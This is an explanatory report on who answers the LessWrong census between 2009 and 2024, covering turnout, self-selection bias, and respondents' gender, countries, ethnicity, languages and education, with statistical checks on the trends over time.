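# Who answers the LessWrong census: demographics from 2009 to 2024

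## What is the LessWrong census, and who has answered it?

LessWrong is a web forum about how people form beliefs, where their judgement goes wrong and what they might do about it. It opened in 2009 around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. Readers call these essays the Sequences, and most of them first appeared on an older blog, Overcoming Bias. Members publish posts, other members comment and vote, and the site promotes some posts to its front page. Many readers found the site through Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which was still the most common answer that respondents to the forum's survey gave in 2024 for how they had found it (57 of 260).

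"Rationalist community" is a loose name for the people who gather around LessWrong, related blogs and local meetups. The best known of these blogs is by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who called it Slate Star Codex until 2020 and has called it Astral Codex Ten since 2021. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

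AI was a topic on LessWrong from the start. Yudkowsky had co-founded a research institute on the subject in 2000, nine years before the forum opened, and he wrote the Sequences partly because he thought people reasoned badly about the dangers of advanced AI. LessWrong became one of the main places to discuss those dangers when few universities or companies took them seriously. That discussion contributed to what people now call AI safety, the research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

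Some people also discovered effective altruism through the forum. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. That share had fallen to 8.2% by the 2020 edition, according to Screwtape's *2022 Survey Results* (2023), the pseudonymous organiser's write-up of a LessWrong census.

Much of the site's content has since come to be about AI. The 2023 census asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" in three years. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) The average answer was 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. A year later, 62 of 260 respondents said they were members of the AI alignment community, and another 75 answered "sorta".

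### The censuses and the people who ran them

The LessWrong census is a voluntary online survey of the forum's users. Someone posts a link, leaves the form open for about a month and publishes the totals. Demographics are only part of the survey. The introduction to *The LessWrong Community Census*, a collection of the recent surveys and their results, ranks knowing the userbase as the survey's second purpose, after giving readers data to argue over and practise on.

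Eleven censuses took place between 2009 and 2024. The names and dates in the table come from *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of survey posts, and the response counts come from the organisers. The last column gives the margin of error for a percentage near 50%, on the generous assumption that the respondents were a random sample.

| Census | Organiser | Results posted | Responses | Margin of error (points) |
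|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Scott Alexander | May 2009 | 166 | 7.6 |
| 2011 | Scott Alexander | December 2011 | 1,090 | 3.0 |
| 2012 | Scott Alexander | December 2012 | 1,195 | 2.8 |
| 2013 | Scott Alexander | January 2014 | 1,636 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | Scott Alexander | January 2015 | 1,503 | 2.5 |
| 2016 | Elo and namespace | May 2016 | 3,083 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | namespace | never | about 300 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | B Jacobs | July 2020 | 61 | 12.5 |
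| 2022 | Screwtape | March 2023 | 186 | 7.2 |
| 2023 | Screwtape | February 2024 | 558 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | Screwtape | March 2025 | 279 | 5.9 |

The numbers in the responses column depend more on who ran the census and how hard they tried to get responses than on how popular LessWrong was.

Alexander was among the most popular writers on the forum when he ran the first five censuses. In 2014 he also began surveying the readers of his own blog. That survey drew 649 people in its first year, well under LessWrong's 1,503, but 5,500 in 2017, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents. By 2016 much of the community had drifted away from the forum to Alexander's blog, Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr. Two users who posted as Elo and namespace took over the census that year, and people reposted the link in the places where former members had gone. This is why it was called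 the "diaspora survey" and why it drew 3,083 responses. The 2016 census is therefore the largest and covers the widest population, so a difference between the 2014 and 2016 results may only mean that the link reached different people.

The next survey, in 2017, had the lowest turnout since 2009. namespace asked for question ideas in April, opened the survey in September, and on 8 October published a post titled "HOWTO: Screw Up The LessWrong Survey and Bring Great Shame To Your Family". No results post followed, and the only available total is "about 300". Low turnout is the most likely reason nobody wrote up the results. One reader guessed this at the time and pointed out that 300 answers were still better than none.

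Nobody ran a census in 2018, 2019 or 2021, though B Jacobs got 61 answers to a short demographic survey in June 2020. Screwtape, who organises rationalist meetups and does not work for LessWrong, revived the census at the end of January 2023 and labelled it the 2022 census. *2022 Survey Results* attributes the fall in numbers mainly to people having lost the annual tradition. Screwtape also thought the number of answers depended on who ran the census. Using karma, the running total of votes on a user's writing, as a measure of renown, he put Elo at about an eighth of Alexander's level and himself at about a fortieth. He recognised that renown alone can't explain the numbers, because Elo's census got twice as many answers as Alexander's last one.

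Recruitment has changed with every census since. For 2022, Screwtape kept the link off other sites because he wanted people who would see it on LessWrong. For 2023, he had it advertised in one place after another so he could watch the responses come in. Of the 544 people who said where they had found it, 413 named LessWrong, 91 named the chat service Discord, and 16 named a rationalist podcast, *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. In 2024, he was busy in December and promoted the survey less, and the number of responses halved.

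A twelfth census opened on 7 December 2025 and closed in January 2026. Screwtape planned to publish an analysis later that month. As of June 2026, LessWrong listed no results for it, so there are no newer figures to compare with those from 2024.

### Who chooses to answer

The census sample is self-selected because respondents chose to take part rather than being picked at random from a list. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the usual alternative. Pew picks American households at random from the postal service's address file and writes to ask the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. For one survey in May and June 2026, it invited 11,184 panel members, of whom 9,750 answered, and it reports a margin of error of 1.4 points. Counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, the response rate is 3%. Pew can calculate this rate because it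 knows whom it asked. Nobody knows how many people saw a link to the LessWrong census, so the census has no response rate.

A survey overrepresents the groups that are more likely to answer it. If half of a forum's users are regulars and half are casual readers, and 10% of the regulars but only 5% of the casual readers fill in a survey, regulars will make up two thirds of the respondents. Doubling the number of answers would not change that share if regulars were still twice as likely to respond.

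There is good evidence that the LessWrong census overrepresents the site's more engaged users. In 2024, 74 of 273 respondents (27%) had written at least one post that reached the front page. Screwtape refused to believe that this was true of users in general and attributed it to the kind of person who takes the survey. Only 45 of the 273 read the site without an account, although on most forums silent readers far outnumber writers. And 111 of 270 had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which are very long.

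The 2022 census similarly found 19 people who regularly attended meetups and 11 who regularly ran them, a ratio that Screwtape did not trust either. Timing probably adds to the effect, because 172 of that year's 186 responses arrived in the first week, and anyone who visited the site once a month had a fair chance of missing the announcement.

The census therefore describes committed users better than it describes readers. This makes it a poor way to estimate the make-up of everyone who has ever read a LessWrong post. The bias matters less when studying the people who wrote the posts and attended the meetups, though its size is unknown.

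### Blanks, chance and misprints

Selection also happens within the form, because people skip some questions, which survey researchers call item non-response. Of the 279 people who took the 2024 census, 274 gave their age, 196 said near the end how comfortable they were with estimating probabilities, and 66 gave an IQ score. People skip questions partly because of the design. The form is long, the basic questions come first, and the call for the latest census said people were welcome to spend five minutes on the demographics and then submit. The figures for age and country therefore cover nearly everyone who took part, but those for IQ cover only the quarter who had a score and chose to report it.

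Then there is chance. The margin of error is the range within which a percentage could vary through luck alone, given the number who answered. For a share *p* among *n* people the usual formula, at the 95% level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In 2024, 135 of the 274 respondents who named a country lived in the United States, or 49.3%. The standard error is about 0.030, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6 points either way, or a range of 43% to 55%. If the 274 people were a random draw from all users, a range calculated this way would contain the true share about 95 times in 100. But they chose whether to respond, which adds error that no formula can calculate, so the 6 points are best read as a minimum.

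The margin of error is even wider when comparing two years, because chance affects both figures. A share near one half would have to change by about 7 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 before chance became a poor explanation.

The formula above breaks down for very small groups, such as a category with six people, where one or two joke answers can noticeably shift the result. Screwtape includes an absurd question each year to see how many people are joking. In 2023 he asked for the probability that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus, and two of 513 people put it at roughly 100%. In 2024 four of 246 gave more than a 1% chance that the Earth is flat. Joke answers at these rates should matter little for any figure of 10% or more, but they could distort a category that holds 1% of respondents.

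Last, some of the printed percentages and counts are wrong. *2022 Survey Results* lists six respondents from New Zealand and gives their share as 6.6%, but six out of 186 is 3.2%. The same error affects France, Canada, Russia, Israel and the "Other" row. In each case the printed figure fits a base of 91, the number of respondents left after subtracting the 95 Americans. The same write-up reports one voting question twice, first with 40 yes and 123 no, then with those numbers reversed. The 2023 figures list 11 married respondents but give their share as 20.4%, which would require 111.

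About a third of the 2022 respondents asked Screwtape to leave them out of the public file, so the raw data available for download is incomplete. Percentages in the following sections therefore come from the published counts wherever those exist.

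## What share of respondents are men, women, transgender or non-binary?

Men have been a large majority in every LessWrong census. In 2024, 251 of 274 respondents (91.6%) gave their sex at birth as male, and 220 of 273 (80.6%) described themselves as cisgender men, meaning men whose sex at birth was male. Most of the difference between these figures comes from transgender respondents, whose gender differs from their sex at birth, and non-binary respondents, who do not identify simply as men or women.

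The table shows each group as a percentage of the people who answered the question. The first two censuses had only one question on the subject, so their rows have just two figures.

| Census | Male (sex) | Female (sex) | Cisgender men | Cisgender women | Transgender women | Transgender men | Non-binary or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 97.0 | 3.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 89.2 | 8.4 | – | – | – | – | – |
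| 2012 | 89.7 | 10.2 | 87.0 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 2013 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 86.7 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 2014 | 88.0 | 12.0 | 83.7 | 10.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 2016 | 83.7 | 16.3 | 76.4 | 13.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 2022 | 88.5 | 11.5 | 83.1 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 75.8 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 8.1 |
| 2024 | 91.6 | 8.4 | 80.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 7.0 |

The table leaves out the unpublished 2017 census and the very small one that Jacobs (2020) wrote up in *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results*.

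The 2009 figure is based on five women out of 165 people. One reader of *Survey Results*, the write-up of that first census, was disappointed by the lack of diversity but not really surprised.

### How the question changed

In 2011, 972 people answered male, 92 female and 7 "transexual", and 19 gave another answer or objected to the question. These categories overlap because a transgender woman could reasonably have chosen either "female" or "transexual", and the totals don't show how many transgender women chose each.

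Readers complained about this in the comments. One warned that anyone who asked for people's sex but not their gender, and then announced that the site had more women, would be "philosophized into a pulp". Another argued that switching the word from "gender" to "sex" would not help, because doctors and parents decide what sex to record by weighing up several physical signs, so even that label is partly a social judgement. The same commenter said the census was really meant to ask about gender.

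In 2012, Scott Alexander split the question into one about sex and one about gender, with separate gender answers for cisgender and transgender people. Every later census in the table has kept this format, with some changes of wording. From 2023, the results also count non-binary people separately from "other".

That last change was useful because some people choose "other" to argue with the question. In 2016, 156 respondents chose it, and namespace, one of that year's organisers, read all their answers. Fifty-five were non-binary and 35 agender (having no gender). Another 21 wrote that they were male, some adding that they did not believe in other genders, and 13 objected that gender does not exist or has only two values. Six more gave answers such as "spiderman". namespace accepted between 90 and 96 answers as real. On the lower count, 3.8% of respondents were non-binary or agender, compared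 with 6.5% in the table.

### Different ways to count women

The share of women in 2024 depends on the definition. Cisgender women were 6.6% of respondents (18 of 273), and including the 14 transgender women raises the share to 11.7% (32 of 273). By sex at birth, 8.4% were female (23 of 274), presumably the 18 cisgender women, the two transgender men and a few people who were non-binary or "other".

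The choice of measure made little difference in 2012, when cisgender women were 8.9% of respondents, people of female birth sex were 10.2%, and all women were 10.3%. By 2023, these figures were 9.6%, 10.7% and 15.5%. The figure for all women rose the most because transgender women became a much larger share of women, from 24 of 174 (14%) in 2014 to 14 of 32 (44%) in 2024.

So anyone quoting "the share of women on LessWrong" should say which figure they mean. The figure for female sex is the closest, though imperfect, match for the 2009 and 2011 figures. The figure for all women is probably better for comparison with an employer's headcount or another survey that only asks people whether they are men or women, since most transgender women would answer "woman".

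### Which changes are larger than chance

According to the write-up of the 2011 census, the percentage of women had tripled since 2009, from 3.0% to 8.4%. If the true share had stayed the same, the probability of an increase that large would be about 1.5%, so some growth is likely. Its size is much less certain because only five women responded in 2009. The margin of error puts that year's share between about 1% and 7%, so the true increase could be anything from slight to sixfold.

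The next jump came in 2016, when the share of female respondents rose from 12.0% to 16.3%. The obvious explanation is that the survey link reached different people that year. To check this, namespace looked only at respondents who were active on LessWrong or at its meetups, of whom 66 of 491 (13.4%) were of female birth sex. He first divided 66 by the 425 respondents of male birth sex, got 15.5%, and concluded that the explanation was wrong, but later corrected the mistake.

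The corrected female share among active LessWrong members was 13.4%, and chance could easily explain the difference from 2014. Among all other respondents it was 17.0% (327 of 1,923). The evidence that these two groups differ is borderline, since a gap this large would have a probability of about 6% if there were no real difference. Still, the gap is in the direction expected if most of the extra women came from the wider diaspora. The fall back to 11.5% in 2022, when the survey link was posted only on LessWrong, is also consistent with this.

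The latest apparent change is a fall. Cisgender women were 52 of 542 respondents in 2023 (9.6%) and 18 of 273 in 2024 (6.6%). If the 2023 share had held, there would have been about 26 of them in 2024, so the whole decline comes to eight people. The standard test asks how often a gap this large would appear if the true share were the same in both years. It uses the shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the numbers of respondents *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the share *p* in both years combined:

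z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p* is 70 out of 815, or 8.6%. The top of the fraction is 3.0 percentage points and the bottom is 2.1, so z is 1.44. By convention, a difference is statistically significant only if z exceeds 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 1.

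The formula assumes that nobody answered both censuses, but some people did. This overlap makes the comparison more sensitive, because the same person normally gives the same answer twice. In 2024, 140 people said they had taken an earlier census. Even if all of them had taken the 2023 one, the probability would only drop to 7 or 8%. A clearer result still wouldn't show that women had left the site, since about a quarter of the 2023 answers came through links posted elsewhere.

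The share of respondents who are transgender women rose from 1.6% in 2014 to 5.1% in 2024. This is the only recent trend that chance can't plausibly explain, since a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The 2023 figure of 5.9%, from a larger sample, also supports the increase.

### Transgender and non-binary respondents

In 2023, 32 transgender women, 3 transgender men and 29 non-binary people answered the census, together making up 11.8% of respondents. In 2024, the counts were 14, 2 and 10, a combined 9.5%.

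These shares are high even for a young group. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 5.1% of American adults under 30 were transgender or non-binary (2.0% transgender, 3.0% non-binary), compared with 1.6% of those aged 30 to 49. About half of census respondents are under 30, so at American rates for their ages, a bit over 3% would be transgender or non-binary. The census figures are about three times that. The comparison is rough because half of the respondents live outside the United States and the census is a volunteer sample.

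Transgender women also outnumber transgender men, by about ten to one in 2023 and seven to one in 2024. *2022 Survey Results* lists six transgender women and no transgender men. The census is therefore more lopsided by birth sex than by gender. In 2024, 91.6% of respondents were male at birth, while 81.3% were men, whether cisgender or transgender.

In the 2012 census, 1.4% of respondents were transgender women, which some readers thought was low. One expected transgender people to be two to five times as common among those likely to come across LessWrong as in the general population. Another pointed to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many rationalists live and where he believed the share of transgender people was well above average. Location can explain only part of the share among respondents, because many of them live in other countries.

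In another exchange, one commenter thought that transgender people would pay more attention than others to which interests count as male or female, because they care a lot about gender, so transgender women would be less likely to turn up on a site full of men. Someone replied that adults often punish children who don't conform, which gives many transgender people strong reasons to suppress some interests early in life and avoid activities that would bring disapproval. If so, a transgender woman may well have grown up with the same hobbies as the boys around her, and may find LessWrong in the same ways.

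Some indirect evidence supports this second view. *Survey Data on Cis and Trans Women Among Haskell Programmers* counted both groups in the 2018, 2019 and 2020 surveys of people who use Haskell, a programming language, and found a similar pattern. If another technical, mostly male group also has many transgender women relative to cisgender women, the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to LessWrong. But the Haskell surveys were also voluntary, and their gender questions were optional, so they may share the census's biases.

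A general rise in the number of young people who describe themselves as transgender probably contributed to the growth since 2014. Pew found a much higher rate among people under 30 than among those in their thirties and forties, which suggests such a rise. Nobody has checked whether this rise is enough to explain a threefold increase on the site.

### Why are there so few women?

The best-supported explanation for the high share of men is that many people find LessWrong through sites used mostly by men. In 2012 the blogs and sites that sent the most respondents were Common Sense Atheism and Hacker News, a news site for programmers, with 20 people each, followed by Reddit with 15. The readers of programming sites are overwhelmingly male. *A Look at Gender Demographics in the Developer Community* reports that only 7% of respondents to the annual State of JavaScript survey are women, non-binary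 or gender-nonconforming. That share did not change in 2022, when the number of respondents rose from 16,085 to 39,471.

The closest equivalent in the LessWrong census for the same year is 17% (31 of 183 respondents were women or "other"). By this measure, LessWrong is less male than one of the audiences it draws on. A later section discusses how much occupation can explain the shortage of women.

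In 2012, Alexander ran a small test of the recruitment idea, based on his impression that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* brought in proportionally more women than other routes did. Women made up 14% of the people who came through the fan fiction, compared with about 10% of all respondents, a difference he called "pretty minor". The difference is somewhat larger if the people who came through the fan fiction are compared with everybody else instead of with a total that includes them. Women were roughly 37 of 262 (14%) in the first group and 83 of 917 (9%) in the second, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The route does seem to matter, although 86% of the people it brought in were men.

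He also compared how long men and women had been in the community, and got an average of 39 months for men and 21 for women. At least one of his figures is wrong, because the same write-up gives an overall average of 26.7 months, and with nine men to every woman it should be about 37. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that women were arriving in greater numbers or leaving sooner.

The tone of the site is harder to assess. Between late 2012 and spring 2013, a user called daenerys published "LW Women", a series of posts made up of anonymous submissions from women on LessWrong. They wrote about growing up as girls, about misogyny and creepiness, and about taking part in the forum. Some objected to the way men on the site talked about women. As daenerys told readers, some of the submissions argued opposite sides.

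In another thread from around that time, commenters discussed how to attract more women and considered whether men could bring in their girlfriends. One man said that his girlfriend already read the site without posting. Another commenter proposed, apparently as a joke, that as many users as possible should learn pickup artistry, a set of techniques for seducing women, so that they would have more girlfriends to convert. Someone else wrote that there were easier ways to attract women than "flirt-to-convert", and mentioned that several anti-sexism bloggers had started taking an interest in LessWrong.

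Threads like these plausibly put some women off, but it is hard to tell how many, because the series couldn't include women who had read a few threads and left. The women who stayed may have done well. A reader who analyzed the 2011 data found that women had an average karma of 1,599, compared with 600 for men, which is not what one would expect if voters were hostile to women's posts. However, karma is very unevenly spread, with a median of 40 that year, and the data included fewer than a hundred women, so two or three prolific writers could account for the whole difference.

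Much of the early forum's interest was in ideas from science fiction and futurism, such as freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them or extending human life by centuries, and women who took the census were more sceptical of some of these ideas than men. In 2011 men gave an average probability of 24.7% that somebody alive today would reach the age of 1,000, while women gave 9.2%. The gap was nearly the same in the 2012 census (24.3% and 10.5%), and a test found it statistically significant (p < 0.001). Men and women gave similar average probabilities for the existence of God (5.9% and 6.2%).

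This fits the idea that the subject matter appealed to fewer women, but the evidence comes from women who came anyway, and they were presumably more interested in such topics than most. It also doesn't explain where the difference comes from. After the 2011 census, one commenter listed sexism on LessWrong, sexism elsewhere and innate differences between men and women as possible causes of the shortage, but did not know how much weight to give each. The census can't show how much each contributed, because it has no answers from women who looked at the site and decided against it.

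## Which countries and ethnic groups do respondents come from?

About half of the people who answer the LessWrong census are American, and nearly four in five are white and not Hispanic. In 2024, 211 of 271 respondents (77.9%) chose "White (non-Hispanic)" as their race. The answers about country and race are best read together, because a sample that draws many of its members from countries such as Germany, Finland and Russia would contain fewer Black and Hispanic people than an American one, even if LessWrong appealed equally to everyone.

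### Countries

The 2011 census did not ask for respondents' country, and several readers complained. One pointed out that the answers would help people judge whether a meetup was feasible where they lived. Scott Alexander added the question in 2012.

The table gives percentages of respondents. Those for 2012 to 2014 are slightly too low because the totals used to calculate them include people who skipped the question. The last column gives the combined percentage for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

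| Census | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Germany | France | Russia | Four English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 54.9 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 | under 1 | 1.1 | 74.9 |
| 2013 | 54.7 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 74.3 |
| 2014 | 54.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 73.8 |
| 2022 | 51.1 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 71.0 |
| 2023 | 49.6 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 65.8 |
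| 2024 | 49.3 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 65.3 |

The American share of respondents fell by about five percentage points between 2014 and 2024, a drop that chance alone would produce roughly one time in ten. The evidence of a fall is stronger for the four English-speaking countries combined, whose drop would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Continental Europe made up much of the difference, with the combined share of Germany, France and Russia rising from 6.9% to 12.8%.

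The order of the countries behind the United States means very little because it changes from year to year. *2022 Survey Results* puts Australia third with 12 respondents and lists only five Canadians. Canada was back to its usual share in 2023, with 39 respondents to Germany's 37 and the United Kingdom's 34. In 2024 the United Kingdom had 19, Canada 18 and Germany 16.

The table leaves out the 2016 diaspora survey, which also asked about country and race. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* used those answers and found that people from India, Israel and Russia were the most interested in freezing the dead for later revival. The few people from further away who find an English-language forum may be unusually keen on its ideas, but these national groups were probably small.

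### First languages

English was the first language of 78.5% of respondents in 2022, 70.7% in 2023 and 71.0% in 2024 (171 of 241). The 2013 figure is unusable because the write-up gives 1,009 native speakers and a share of 67.8%, but 1,009 is 61.7% of the 1,636 people who took part. English was the first language of either 73% or 80% of those who answered, depending on which number is the misprint.

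Many respondents speak nothing else. In 2023, 250 of 460 (54%) said they were fluent in only one language.

Russian speakers made up 4.3%, 4.7% and 4.1% of respondents in the last three censuses. In each census, their number is close to the number of people who give Russia as their country (22 speakers and 20 people in Russia in 2023, 10 and 7 in 2024), which suggests that most of them live in Russia rather than abroad.

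The 2024 count of native German speakers looks wrong. It fell from 43 people (9.2%) in 2023 to 7 (2.9%) in 2024, while the share of respondents from Germany barely changed. In 2024, respondents from Germany outnumbered native German speakers by more than two to one. Some of them may be foreigners or may have skipped the language question, but a counting error seems more likely. In 2023 the spreadsheet listed German as three separate languages, and Screwtape had to add the entries together by hand. The same split may have gone unnoticed in 2024.

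### Ethnic groups

The 2011 write-up reported that the share of non-white respondents had risen from 6% in 2009 to just under 10%, counting Hispanic people as non-white. Since 6% of the 2009 sample is about ten people, that rise could easily be due to chance.

The percentages in the next table are of respondents who answered the question, except in 2011, when they are of all 1,090 respondents. "South Asian" is the census's "Asian (Indian subcontinent)" category.

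| Census | White, not Hispanic | Hispanic | East Asian | South Asian | Middle Eastern | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 86.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 85.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2013 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 2014 | 86.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 82.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | – | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 78.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
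| 2024 | 77.9 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.9 |

The percentages in the 2022 row add up to more than 100%. They appear to be calculated from a total of 179 people, but the counts add up to 182, perhaps because three Middle Eastern respondents were also counted under "Other". With a total of 182, the white share would be 81.3%.

The share of white respondents fell from 86.9% in 2014 to 77.9% in 2024, a gap that would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. The change in respondents' countries doesn't explain the drop, because Germany, France and Russia are also mostly white. Hispanic, East Asian, South Asian and Black respondents account for about half of the nine points. Their combined share rose from 9.1% in 2014 to 13.7% in 2024, though it had already been 11.3% in 2012. The rest of the drop was offset by increases in Middle Eastern respondents and in "Other", which in 2024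 includes three people who gave their race as Jewish.

The white share of respondents has fallen somewhat, but much of the change comes from people who did not pick any of the main categories.

### American categories for a half-foreign sample

The census uses the racial categories of American official forms, which readers from elsewhere have found odd. After the 2011 census, one commenter asked whether a Spaniard was "White Hispanic" or just white, and if just white, how moving to another continent could change his race. The commenter also asked why Spain and Portugal should have their own category if Italy and Scandinavia did not. They thought the question was meant to find out about cultural background and that country of origin would do this better, since Turks and white Americans would share a box on the form despite differing more in culture than white and Hispanic Americans do.

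Another critic, writing years later on Alexander's blog, argued that the American idea of race mixes up a person's ancestry with how other people classify that person. Ancestry matters for inherited diseases and classification matters for discrimination, and "Hispanic" fits neither very well because it is a cultural label left over from the Spanish empire.

The confusion may have affected the results. In 2013, 73 people appeared as "White (Hispanic)", but a year later only 32 appeared as "Hispanic", a fall much too large to be due to chance. *SSC Survey*, the form for a companion survey of Alexander's blog readers, has a note explaining that "Hispanic" is used mostly in the United States. If the LessWrong form gained a similar note in 2014, some southern Europeans may have stopped ticking the box.

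Under the same form's instructions, people with more than one possible country choose the one they most identify with. Respondents who read the LessWrong question that way could have named a country they left long ago. An Indian programmer in Seattle might have answered India or the United States, depending on how they read the question.

### How American respondents compare with Americans

The fairest comparison would be between American respondents and Americans of the same age. The published totals do not break down race by country, but they do limit the possible share of some groups. Four respondents in 2024 were Black, so even if all four were American, they would make up only 3.0% of that year's 135 American respondents. About one American in eight is Black, so a representative group of 135 would include about 17. In 2014, when the sample was much larger, the highest possible share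 was 1.5% (12 of 822).

Hispanic people are also underrepresented. Even if all ten Hispanic respondents in 2024 were American, they would make up only 7.4% of American respondents, while Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. These gaps are too large to be due to chance or to the mix of countries respondents come from.

The ceiling is less informative for Asian respondents. If all 23 of them in 2024 were American, they would be 17% of the American group, well above the Asian share of the country. The true figure must be lower, since at least three respondents came from India. In an early thread, one commenter compared LessWrong's respondents with the American students who got the top mark in an advanced physics exam in 2008. Of those students, 28.3% were Asian and 62.0% were white, while only 3.8% of LessWrong's respondents at the time were Asian. Even the 17% ceiling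 is low by that standard, which is surprising for a site with so many programmers.

Nobody in these threads had a good explanation. One early commenter was willing to bet that LessWrong would still fall short after correcting for the links between ethnicity and social class, but didn't do the calculation.

### What four people can show

The census had four Black respondents in both 2023 and 2024. Their share rose from 0.7% to 1.5% because the number of people answering the question fell from 550 to 271.

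Chance could easily produce this result. The two censuses had eight Black respondents between them, and 33% of all the answers came from 2024. If the true share was the same in both years, each of the eight had a 33% probability of falling in the 2024 sample, so the expected number there is 2.6. The probability of four or more is:

P(4 or more) = Σ C(8, *k*) × 0.33^*k* × 0.67^(8−*k*), for *k* from 4 to 8 ≈ 0.25

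An apparent doubling at least this large would therefore occur about a quarter of the time with no real change. Four people out of 271 is also compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.4% to nearly 4%, and four out of 550 with one from 0.2% to nearly 2%. Some people took both censuses, so these could be the same four people.

Screwtape also tends to merge very small groups into "Other", which is probably why the 2022 results have no line for Black respondents. If one fewer Black respondent had answered in 2024, that year's results might have omitted the category too.

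### The missing regions

China has never appeared in the published country lists for the years in the table above. Since 2022 Screwtape has generally listed any country with more than three respondents, so China had at most three in each of the last three censuses. The same is true of every country in Africa and Latin America. Brazil had 15 respondents in 2014, as many as France, but has since dropped off the list. In 2012 Alexander gave Kenya, Pakistan and Iceland as examples of exotic locations, with one respondent each.

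India had 17 respondents in 2014, 11 in 2023 and 3 in 2024, which is very few for its population. Alexander calculated that in 2014 LessWrong had one respondent for every 358,390 Americans and one for every 73.6 million Indians, so the American rate was about 200 times higher.

Most Asian respondents seem to be from Western countries. The 2023 census had 27 East Asian respondents, but no East Asian country or language had enough people to appear in the lists.

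Language is the obvious explanation, and commenters argued about it in the thread with the physics comparison. One thought it couldn't fully explain the pattern, because many educated people in China, Japan and Korea can read and write English, yet LessWrong seemed to have more Russians than people from all three combined. Another replied that reading English was not enough, because the site's users wrote almost like native speakers, which takes years of consuming English material, and that Russians who look beyond Russian sources usually turn to English ones. The first commenter answered that relatives in China also turned to English sources, but none of them read enough English to become that fluent.

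The per-capita figures give this argument some support. Finland, where most people speak good English, had one respondent for every 154,685 inhabitants in 2013, more than twice the American rate. France had one for every 4.1 million. India is harder to explain, because it has many fluent English speakers and programmers but fewer respondents than Russia.

Readers in China face another barrier because recent censuses have used Google Forms and the government blocks Google, so they would need a way around the block to open the survey. Many of the sites that send people to LessWrong are also hard to reach from China, and Chinese internet users have their own large discussion platforms. The census probably undercounts Chinese readers for this reason, though nobody knows by how much.

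The best explanation for why few respondents come from India, Africa and Latin America may be that communities recruit people like their existing members. In 2024, 33 of 260 respondents had come to LessWrong through a friend, and many more through English-language blogs. A reader of the 2011 results warned that newcomers' opinions are not independent of existing members' opinions, so an initial bias could easily persist. This applies at least as well to nationality, since people mostly have friends in their own country.

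## What education, work and religion do respondents report?

Seven in ten respondents to the 2024 LessWrong census had at least a bachelor's degree, 58% worked or studied in computing, and 78% were atheists. Atheists have been a large majority since the first census. The computing majority is newer, and most of the growth came from AI, which rose from 3.5% of respondents in 2016 to 18.0% in the early 2023 census.

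### Degrees

The table shows the highest degree respondents had earned, as percentages of those who answered the question. The rows from 2012 on add up to slightly less than 100% because a few people chose "other" or the figures are rounded. The write-up of the 2009 census has no figures on education.

| Census | None | High school | Two-year degree | Bachelor's | Master's | PhD | MD, JD or similar | Bachelor's or higher |
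|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 38.8 | – | – | 37.1 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 61.2 |
| 2012 | 4.7 | 28.4 | 3.7 | 37.4 | 16.4 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 61.9 |
| 2013 | 5.2 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 34.3 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 61.8 |
| 2014 | 5.0 | 23.3 | 4.3 | 37.2 | 18.6 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 65.9 |
| 2016 | 4.2 | 26.8 | 4.6 | 35.5 | 18.1 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 62.7 |
| 2022 | 3.3 | 19.0 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 72.3 |
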